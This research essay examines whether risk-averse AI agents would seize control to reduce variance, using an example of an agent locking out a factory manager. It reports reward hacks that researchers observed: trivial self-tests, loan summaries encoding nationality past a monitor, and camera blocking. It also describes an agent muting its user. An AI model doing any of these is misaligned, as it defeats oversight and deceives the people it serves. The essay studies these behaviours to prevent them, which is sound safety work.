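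A guard against gaining power would need a way to measure power. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) offers one candidate, empowerment, which is the degree of control that an agent's actions give it over what happens next. The paper's method evaluates agents from records of their behaviour without specifying a goal. The two groups that developed the older impact measures had reservations about empowerment. Turner and colleagues objected that it depends too much on how one encodes the agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that an agent could replace the sushi on the belt with a vase and have the same empowerment as before.

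## Shortening the agent's horizon

An impact penalty adds to the drawbacks of taking control, whereas a shorter horizon makes the agent ignore most of the benefit. Taking control usually has immediate drawbacks and reduces variance later, so a myopic agent, which optimises only for the current step or a short horizon, may not find it worthwhile.

### How soon control pays off

Suppose that to cut off the factory manager, the agent must rewire the ordering system, which reduces output by 50 units once, with no further loss. With λ = 0.05, the agent still gains 20 points for each day without the manager's orders. That adds up to 40 points after two days and 60 after three, so the agent rewires the system if it looks three days ahead but not if it looks only two days ahead. An agent with a two-day horizon won't rewire the system later either, because its horizon moves forward each day and the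 calculation stays the same.

In the original example, Lock-out lowered output by 1 unit a day. It gains 19 points on the first day, so even the shortest horizon does not help the manager.

More generally, let C be the initial cost of control, c its daily cost, and σ² the variance it removes each day. An agent with a horizon of T days gains from control if

T × (λσ² − c) > C.

Designers who rely on myopia need a T small enough to make this false for every harmful form of control within the agent's reach. Delayed effects help, because if the rewiring took effect only the next day, a one-day agent would give up nothing for it.

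The condition assumes that the manager makes a separate decision each day. If the manager gives the same order on both days, the two-day total has a variance of 1,600. Removing that variance is worth 80 points, so the two-day agent gives up the 50 points to do it. Designers therefore need a shorter horizon when the source of variance is lasting.

Many agents discount the future instead of ignoring it past a certain day. If each day counts for γ times as much as the day before, 20 points a day add up to 20/(1 − γ), and the agent leaves the manager alone as long as γ is below 0.6. But the weight on future days never reaches zero, so a large enough benefit in the distant future can still lead the agent to interfere with the manager.

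### Letting an overseer look ahead

An agent that cares only about today would never order parts for next week. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), the main current method, gets around this by having an overseer look ahead on the agent's behalf. Sebastian Farquhar, who also worked on path-specific objectives, developed it with colleagues at Google DeepMind. As *MONA* defines it, the agent picks the action a in state s that maximises

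r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning also passes later rewards back to earlier actions, so it can reinforce a step because of what the step made possible. MONA doesn't.

MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by behaving in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence. An influence diagram shows why MONA removes the motive for the first step. Unlike an ordinary agent, a MONA agent has no control incentive over later states and rewards, only over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. It can still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step.

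### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The researchers tried MONA in three settings, and in each they compared it with an ordinary agent given the same step-by-step rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were correct, but not how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests, but its code did better on a separate set of tests.

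In episode 43 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since correct but trivial tests should earn just as much in the first step. Lindner thought the rating model probably had a bias towards comprehensive tests. So the result depends partly on the overseer rating trivial tests slightly lower, even if it doesn't recognise them as the set-up for a hack.

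In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, with hardly any penalties, by describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers switched the nationality labels.

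The third setting is closest to the lock-out. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected one going in. The agent could score twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera. The researchers varied the horizon from 1 step to 50. With a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in one box, but it blocked the camera once the horizon was long enough to include the second reward. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent did so only at longer horizons, as the payback condition would suggest.

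In this setting, a program that could do the task properly provided the approval. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons became incompetent, but agents with some longer horizons still behaved well. Lindner put the workable range at roughly 5 to 15 steps. Designers of a real system wouldn't know where that range ended, because they wouldn't know how many steps the hack takes.

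In a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed from the released data that a neural network trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5 per cent of runs, while the MONA version never did. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of runs, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. Heath notes that an agent has no opportunity to cheat if it fails at everything. The trials were also small, mostly run once each, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original.

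### Approval that lets the future back in

The protection weakens if the overseer's approval depends on what actually happens. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality to the frozen model through the summary's tone.

Prediction can have the same effect. Filan argued that an overseer is safe if they don't foresee that an action will lead to a high reward, or if they do but also see that the method is bad. The problem arises when they foresee the high reward but not how the agent will get it. For example, an agent might set up a company that will obviously make a profit, though nobody can predict how. Lindner agreed that this could happen, especially if the approval came from a prediction market, but expected it to be uncommon when people simply think an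 action through.

Restricting approval to plans that people understand also rules out some very good plans. *MONA* gives the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. The researchers prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would earn from each position, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. They still expected the method to reduce performance and advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could usually detect and fix. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists MONA among the remedies for agents that do long tasks. Lindner most wanted to see a realistic demonstration next.

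### Adding a risk measure

None of these agents was risk-averse. The simplest way to make one so is to apply the risk measure to the immediate reward and then add the average approval:

ρ(r_I) + E[r_A].

This combination is untested. In the factory, its effect on the manager depends on what the overseer cares about. Suppose each step is one day and a lock-out would last 30 days. The table gives Lock-out's score relative to Plain on the first day, with the approval covering the other 29.

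| What the overseer rates | Lock-out costs 50 once | Lock-out costs 1 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −30 | +19 |
| Average output over the rest of the month | −30 | −10 |
| Average output and its steadiness | +550 | +570 |

An overseer who rates the agent on average output protects the manager even from the lock-out that loses little output, because 29 more days of that loss outweigh the 19 points the agent would gain today. The same overseer might approve of talking the manager into permanently high orders. An overseer who also values steadiness gives the agent back the whole motive that the short horizon removed.

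A firm could easily appoint such an overseer by accident. If it bought a cautious agent, it would naturally ask whether each action will keep the plant running smoothly. The agent might propose a notice period for new orders, then a limit on their size, and then a rule that it must confirm them. The overseer would approve each proposal on its own merits. The manager would lose control even though MONA removes the agent's reason to plan such a series.

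Designers also have to exclude the overseer's approval from the risk measure, since the overseer's opinion is itself a source of human-caused variance. Suppose a frank proposal earns an approval of 30 or −10 with equal probability, and a vague one always earns 5. The frank proposal has the higher average, 10, but its variance is 400. If the agent is penalized for variance in approval, the frank proposal scores −10, and the agent submits the vague one, which still scores 5.

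### Training against the worst responses

Language models are already commonly trained with something close to this design. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes a response, a second model trained on people's preferences scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lindner described RLHF as more or less MONA already, because developers typically optimise one response at a time against a judgement of its quality.

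*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average score in this procedure with CVaR. For each prompt x, the model samples several responses Y, and training raises the average score of the worst fraction q. The objective is

E_x[CVaR_q(G(x, Y))],

where G is the score minus a penalty for straying from the original model. This has the same form as the split risk measure. What people ask stays on the outside, under a plain average, and the risk measure applies only to the model's own random choice of words. The model can therefore do better only by writing fewer bad responses. There is no manager to lock out, and training draws the prompts from a fixed list that the model can't change.

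Pooling all the prompts before taking the worst fraction would mean that the worst responses came mostly from difficult requests. A model that could influence what people asked would then gain by steering them towards easy ones.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model whose caution the user can adjust. The user chooses q, and a small added network turns it into a blend of five sets of changes to the model's weights. This adds about 1 per cent to the number of parameters. Training uses another way of writing CVaR,

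CVaR_q(G) = the maximum over η of η − (1/q)·E[max(η − G, 0)],

in which the best η (eta) is the boundary of the worst fraction. The system learns to predict that boundary for each prompt and value of q, whereas the earlier method ranked a batch of responses and trained on the lowest.

Liu and colleagues trained the model at five values of q from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at values in between. The table shows results for a small language model, Pythia-70M, on two of the three tasks: avoiding harmful responses and finishing film reviews positively. Each score is an average over the worst fifth or worst four-fifths of responses.

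| Model | Harmlessness, worst fifth | Harmlessness, worst four-fifths | Reviews, worst fifth | Reviews, worst four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Original, given q in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Trained only for q = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only for q = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained separately for each q | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
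| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model performed nearly as well as models trained separately for each risk level, while stating the risk level in the untrained model's prompt achieved much less. Training for close to the average score (q = 0.9) left the worst fifth of reviews worse than before training, although the review scores varied a lot between runs. Extreme caution reduced performance very little on harmlessness and more on reviews. A separate language model judge preferred the separately trained models to the adjustable one in 52 to 56 per cent of safety comparisons. Liu and colleagues leave open how a developer should choose q, and warn that someone could misuse the setting to make a model less careful.

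### From single responses to long tasks

When the same objective is used on a long task, Y is everything that happens until the task ends, rather than a piece of text. This includes what other people do, so the model can improve its worst cases by controlling those people.

Suppose an agent spends an afternoon preparing a report. In nine runs out of ten it scores 90, and in the tenth the user changes the instructions halfway and it scores 40, for an average of 85. If the agent mutes incoming messages until it finishes, the user can't interrupt, and a scorer who goes by the original instructions gives every run 84. A risk-neutral agent keeps listening because 85 is higher than 84, but an agent with q = 0.1 compares 40 with 84 and mutes the user.

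Training on one response at a time would avoid this, because muting the messages earns no reward by itself and an overseer would probably object. Training only on the final score encourages it, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists such training among the causes of reward hacking in agents because it leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) limits the worst outcomes in multi-step tasks by scoring the risk of each step. In tests with four language models, high risk scores were much rarer than under the methods it was compared with. In the report example, such a limit would discourage the agent from muting the user if the scorer counts muting as risky, but may encourage it if the scorer counts only errors in the report.

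### Fast control and long steps

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers handled this by penalising long programs, and argued that people can detect and fix such hacks more easily than those spread over many steps.

That argument holds only if steps are short. If one step is a day of unsupervised work, an agent with a one-step horizon still has time to revoke the manager's access, run the plant alone and benefit from the steadier output before anyone rates what it did. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up something that people couldn't reverse.

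A safe horizon may also stop being safe as the agent improves. The lock-out that used 50 units took three days to produce a net gain. If the agent became a better programmer and could do the same rewiring with 15 units, it would have a net gain on the first day. The designers would have to keep shortening the horizon as more forms of control became worthwhile within it.

### Long-term aims from short-term training

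An agent whose training is short-sighted may still learn to plan ahead. Language models are trained to predict one word fragment at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. *MONA* warns that if developers succeed in giving a model a lasting character, the model may pursue hacks that its training never encouraged. A model that had developed the goal of a predictable factory next year might therefore give up 30 points today to shut the manager out.

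If the model made that choice during training, the training would work against it. In the camera task, the researchers started with a network that always cheated, and MONA trained it to push in a single box about as quickly as it trained a new network. The cheating network had no reason to hide its cheating, though. Lindner accepts that a model already planning far ahead could try to make its plans earn approval, but thinks myopic training is unlikely to produce such a model from scratch.

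An agent may also take the first step towards control for another reason. Suppose the rewiring happens to improve the ordering system enough to repay its 50 units on the same day. A one-day agent would do the rewiring without considering the manager. With the new system in place, locking the manager out might cost only 1 unit, and the agent would do that the next day. The researchers acknowledge that, because of this possibility, they cannot prove that a short horizon rules out longer hacks, but they consider finding one by luck much less dangerous than searching for it.

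### Slow risks

Precautions also tend to require a sacrifice now and reduce variance later, so a short horizon discourages them too. Suppose that skipping a machine's service saves 5 units today but creates a one-in-ten chance of a breakdown next month that would lose 900. The average loss is 90 and the variance is 72,900, so a far-sighted agent with λ = 0.05 would give up as much as 90 + 3,645 = 3,735 units to prevent it. An agent with a two-day horizon would skip the service to save 5 units, because the breakdown would happen too late to affect its decision.

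Tuning the horizon may not help. Suppose the spare stock costs 12 units once instead of 1 unit a day. It removes 75 units of variance, worth 3.75 points a day, so its total benefit exceeds its cost on the fourth day. The lock-out that costs 50 units reaches that point on the third day. Any horizon long enough for the agent to buy the stock is therefore long enough for it to lock out the manager.

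Under MONA, the overseer can approve of the service and the stock and disapprove of the lock-out. But the agent then guards only against the slow risks the overseer has thought of, and one reason to build a cautious agent is that people overlook such risks. The overseer would also have to care about unlikely disasters without valuing steadiness for its own sake.

Designers could instead judge the agent by its worst periods over the long run. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives a method for this in problems with finitely many states and actions. The method controls how often costly periods occur and how bad they are, so it would count the breakdown however late it came. But a one-off cost has no effect on this measure if the run is long enough. The worst quarter of days averages 70 under Plain and 90 after the rewiring, so the agent would shut the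 manager out whether the rewiring cost 50 units or 50,000.

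## What trained language models show so far

The designs above assume that developers can set an agent's attitude to risk. Several also require the agent to treat variance caused by people differently from variance caused by machines or the weather. Researchers have made some progress in training language models to be risk-averse, but they have barely tested whether these models respond differently to a risk depending on its source.

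### Training a cautious character

Dhoot and colleagues first described the agent they wanted in twelve plain-English "constitutions", each with 8 to 13 first-person statements about risk and resources. All twelve specify constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with α = 0.01 per dollar, the level Forethought uses to illustrate paying an AI to cooperate.

They then trained four models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as if they were always given the constitution. During training, each model answered open-ended questions without the constitution, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. A frozen copy of the same model, which was given the constitution, assigned a probability to each word of the answer, and training moved the first model's probabilities towards the copy's.

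In the main test, models chose among lotteries with stated prizes and probabilities. Training on the best constitution raised the share of choices that matched the target from 10 to 86 per cent in Gemma-4-12B and from 14 to 91 per cent in Gemma-4-31B. Two Qwen models improved much less, from 44 to 54 per cent (Qwen3.5-9B) and from 19 to 39 per cent (Qwen3.8-27B). With the constitution in the prompt, all four scored 85 to 88 per cent, so the Qwen models could follow it when prompted, but training largely failed to make them do so without the prompt.

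The amount of training mattered more than most details of the wording. The Gemma models barely changed over the first two million tokens (word fragments) and then improved sharply, so a developer who stopped early might have abandoned a method that works. The Qwen models improved early and levelled off. As a control, the researchers used the same method to train the models to be the keeper of a small-town mineral museum. That raised Gemma-4-12B's score to only 22 per cent, so most of its gain came from the constitutions' content about risk.

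Other tests changed the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a longer document or replacing numbers with words such as "likely". On these tests, the trained Qwen models matched the target in 90 and 95 per cent of cases, far ahead of Qwen models trained directly on lottery questions. This is surprising because they had scored poorly on the lotteries. One possible reason is that the lottery test required models to think briefly and return only a label, whereas the constitutions require them to write out the calculation.

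The training also had side effects. Gemma-4-31B became too cautious and turned down more bets that the target agent would accept, which could make small, safe thefts more tempting. All four models became more inclined to choose earlier rewards. In the factory, this could discourage slow precautions as well as expensive lock-outs.

Under the constitutions, the model should be risk-averse only about its own resources and should follow a user's preferences when handling the user's money. Gemma-4-31B's caution score rose from 23 to 81 per cent for its own computing time, but only from 21 to 26 per cent for a user's money. Gemma-4-12B didn't separate the two as well, and its score for a user's money rose from 23 to 57 per cent. The narrower effect in the larger model may also be a failure to generalise, since its caution about lives saved didn't change either.

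### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Developers can't safely or cheaply train a model on real choices with enormous stakes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, 2026) therefore trained models on prizes of up to $100 and tested them on astronomically large ones. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in 2 per cent of the cases with astronomical prizes. Training on worked answers raised this to about 70 per cent, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, raised it to 52 per cent. With activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity as it runs, the rate was 39 per cent.

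Even the best of these models took the gamble in nearly a third of cases. A separate model trained to score answers ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6 per cent of the time, but recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

Dhoot and colleagues repeated three of these recipes on their own four models. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the target option at astronomical stakes. "Ties" means that some of the worked answers involved exactly equally good options.

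| Model | Untrained | Worked answers | Worked answers with ties | DPO | Best constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41 | 69 | 46 | 41 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4 | 63 | 58 | 7 | 87 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 12 | 12 | 39 | 31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3 | 34 | 87 | 4 | 97 |

A developer can make some models risk-averse at very high stakes, but no recipe worked well on all four models, so the developer would have to check each new model separately. The 69 per cent figure also excludes some responses that the researchers couldn't read as an answer.

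### Caution that nobody set

Models can also become risk-averse without any training aimed at risk. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty systematically increases risk aversion.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured how this caution changes with the stakes. They offered models a 50/50 bet that paid either half or one and a half times its average, and looked for the smallest sure amount each model would take instead. The gap between that amount and the average is the risk premium. As the average rose from $10 to $10 million, the premium grew from about 5 to 15 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 per cent of neutral throughout.

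These figures give a rough idea of how such a model might treat the factory manager. A bet with average m has a variance of 0.25m², so a premium of r per cent of m corresponds to λ = 0.04r/m. The factory's average output is 100 units, so λ = 0.0004r per unit, whatever a unit is worth. The table applies this to a plant whose average daily output is worth $10 or $10 million.

| Model | Premium at $10 | λ in the factory | Premium at $10 million | λ in the factory |
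|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0 | 8% | 0.0032 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 0.002 | 15% | 0.006 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 0.004 | 24% | 0.0096 |

Lock-out becomes worthwhile at λ = 0.0025 and spare stock only at about 0.0133. By these thresholds, all four models would lock the manager out of the $10 million plant, three would not lock out the manager of the $10 plant, and none would hold spare stock at either. These results assume that a model would treat risk in a factory as it treats risk in a lottery and would have no objection to overriding a manager, so they are not a forecast of what the models would do.

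The premiums also show that these models don't have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). A CARA agent that gave up 5 per cent to avoid the $10 bet would have an α of about 0.04. It would value the $10 million bet at only about $17 more than its worst outcome of $5 million, a premium of almost 50 per cent.

Newer models are generally moving towards risk neutrality. GPT-4.1 valued a coin flip for 20 tokens of play money at about 7.6 tokens, and GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which is as close to the average payout of 10 as the test could measure. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly just calculate the average. Claude Opus 5 is an exception, and the later Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

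Models tend to stop choosing the option with the higher average when a scenario involves duties or long-term effects. In one scenario, an AI could either make a guaranteed share of its decisions without human review or gamble on a larger share. Opus 5 took a guaranteed 14 per cent over a gamble that averaged 45 per cent, explaining that it should not try to maximise its independence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 per cent because the gamble's 45 per cent average was higher.

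Opus 5's answer looks like strong risk aversion, but it may mostly reflect a view about oversight. A model with that view might not interfere with the factory manager, however risk-averse it was.

### Lotteries without a source

None of these three studies of risk attitudes, by Dhoot, Zhang and Mikaelson and their colleagues, tests whether a model would try to control the source of a risk. The lottery benchmark from Zhang and colleagues labels its options "cooperate", "rebel" and "steal", but those names appear only in the answer key. The model sees probabilities and prizes, but no person or machine that produces the outcomes. It can avoid a gamble by choosing another option, but it can't insure against the gamble or change what makes it uncertain. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* doesn't test this either, because it applies CVaR fine-tuning to the model's own choice of words.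 Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

Some experiments let models pay to reduce risk. In the market simulation in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), insurance coverage reached 82 per cent when language models made the firms' decisions and 41 per cent when fixed rules did. *InsurAgent* (2025) found that models playing householders overestimated how likely people were to buy flood insurance. These results suggest that models readily choose insurance, but neither experiment compares a risk that comes from people with an equal risk from another source.

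Experiments on ambiguity vary what the model knows. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls and an urn with an unknown mixture. Most models almost always chose the known urn, a much stronger preference than people typically show. A model like that might also give up a lot to learn a new manager's plans, or to make them irrelevant. The experiment didn't test this, because the models couldn't look inside the unknown urn or replace it.

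### People compared with random devices

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tests how far models say they trust a human expert and an algorithm, and which one they choose to rely on. As the title indicates, the biases are inconsistent, so asking a model about its attitude to people would be a poor substitute for watching what it does.

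*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) reports the closest existing test of whether the source of a risk affects a model's choices. The model plays a trust game, starting with $10 and sending some of it to another player. The amount sent is tripled, and the other player may return part of it. In some versions, a random device with the same record of past returns determines how much comes back. The other player still keeps the rest, so generosity gives the model the same reason to send money in both cases.

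Kumar and colleagues also trained copies of the model, Qwen3-32B, on invented articles and reports. People mostly use AI to help others in one set of documents and to exploit others in another. The table shows the average amount sent, in dollars, after ten past exchanges.

| Training documents | Person, good record | Device, good record | Person, bad record | Device, bad record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
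| None | 6.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Helpful users | 8.6 | 8.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Exploitative users | 7.3 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 7.2 |

The original model was no more cautious with people than with devices. The model given text about exploitative users sent almost nothing to a person with a bad record but most of its money to a device with the same record. So a language model can learn to treat the same history differently depending on whether a person produced it. The factory needs the opposite pattern, though, with more caution toward machines than toward people.

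Developers could cause this by accident, because real reports about the misuse of AI end up in training data. When documents about exploitative users made up only 1 per cent of the training text, the model endorsed their view of users 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after training on ordinary web text. The effect on behaviour was less regular than this effect on stated beliefs. In a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the version trained on exploitative users again sent less to a person with a bad record ($1.5) than to a device ($3.5), but the version trained on helpful users sent even more to the device ($6.5).

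The amount sent also depends on how much the model expects to get back, so it doesn't measure dislike of variance alone. The model also couldn't pay to have a device decide instead of the person. No published experiment appears to vary the source of a risk and also let the model pay to remove it.

### A test in the factory

The factory example could be turned into such an experiment. Suppose a machine and the manager each change output by +20 or −20, independently and with equal probability, and there is no other noise. Each then contributes a variance of 400. The model can pay to replace the machine's controller or to cut off the manager's access, and either action completely removes one source of variance without changing average output. Each trial offers one of these actions at a stated price. The researchers test both actions at the same prices to find the most the model will pay for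 each.

A model that pays for the controller but not for the lock-out may give no weight to variance from people, or it may be averse to that variance but refuse to override a manager. Insurance can separate these explanations because it removes the variance's effect on the agent's score and leaves the manager in charge. The table gives the highest price that several kinds of agent would pay under the mean-variance score with λ = 0.05.

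| Agent | Fix the machine | Insure against the machine | Lock out the manager | Insure against the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Averse to all variance | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Averse to all variance, but won't override people | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Split risk measure | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Averse only to human-caused variance | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The constitutions that Dhoot and colleagues wrote might produce the third pattern, because they also steer the model away from "unsanctioned" ways of gaining resources. Such a model would be safe for the manager as long as that restraint held. Under pressure, it might behave quite differently from a model with a split risk measure, which has no risk-based reason to shut the manager out.

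The description of the factory would have to give the machine and the manager identical records and swap them between trials. A model may still assume that managers have good reasons for their orders and that a lock-out would therefore lower average output, so the researchers should ask it to forecast average output under each option, as Kumar and colleagues did for expected returns. To test whether the model is responding to rank, they could also add a supplier's clerk whose choices cause the same variance but who has no authority over the agent, and check whether the model would override the clerk but not the manager.

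With 400 trials of each action at each price, the test would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between how often the model fixes the machine and how often it locks out the manager. The researchers should repeat the test with stakes of several sizes, because frontier models become more cautious as the stakes rise. They should also run a version that gives the model an administrator's account, a budget and a month of production records instead of a menu. Newer models tend to calculate averages when given the numbers, so a menu could make them look more risk-neutral than they would be at work.

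The most useful comparison would be between a model before and after risk-aversion training. The existing training and tests don't link caution to the source of a risk, so a model may learn to dislike variance in general. It would then pay more both to fix the machine and to lock out the manager. If a unit of output is worth $10, an agent with exactly the target risk aversion, α = 0.01 per dollar, would pay up to $132.50 a day for either. Developers could then try training the model on lotteries with a stated source of risk, using risk-averse answers when the source is a machine and risk-neutral answers when it is a person, and test it on machines and people that didn't appear in training.
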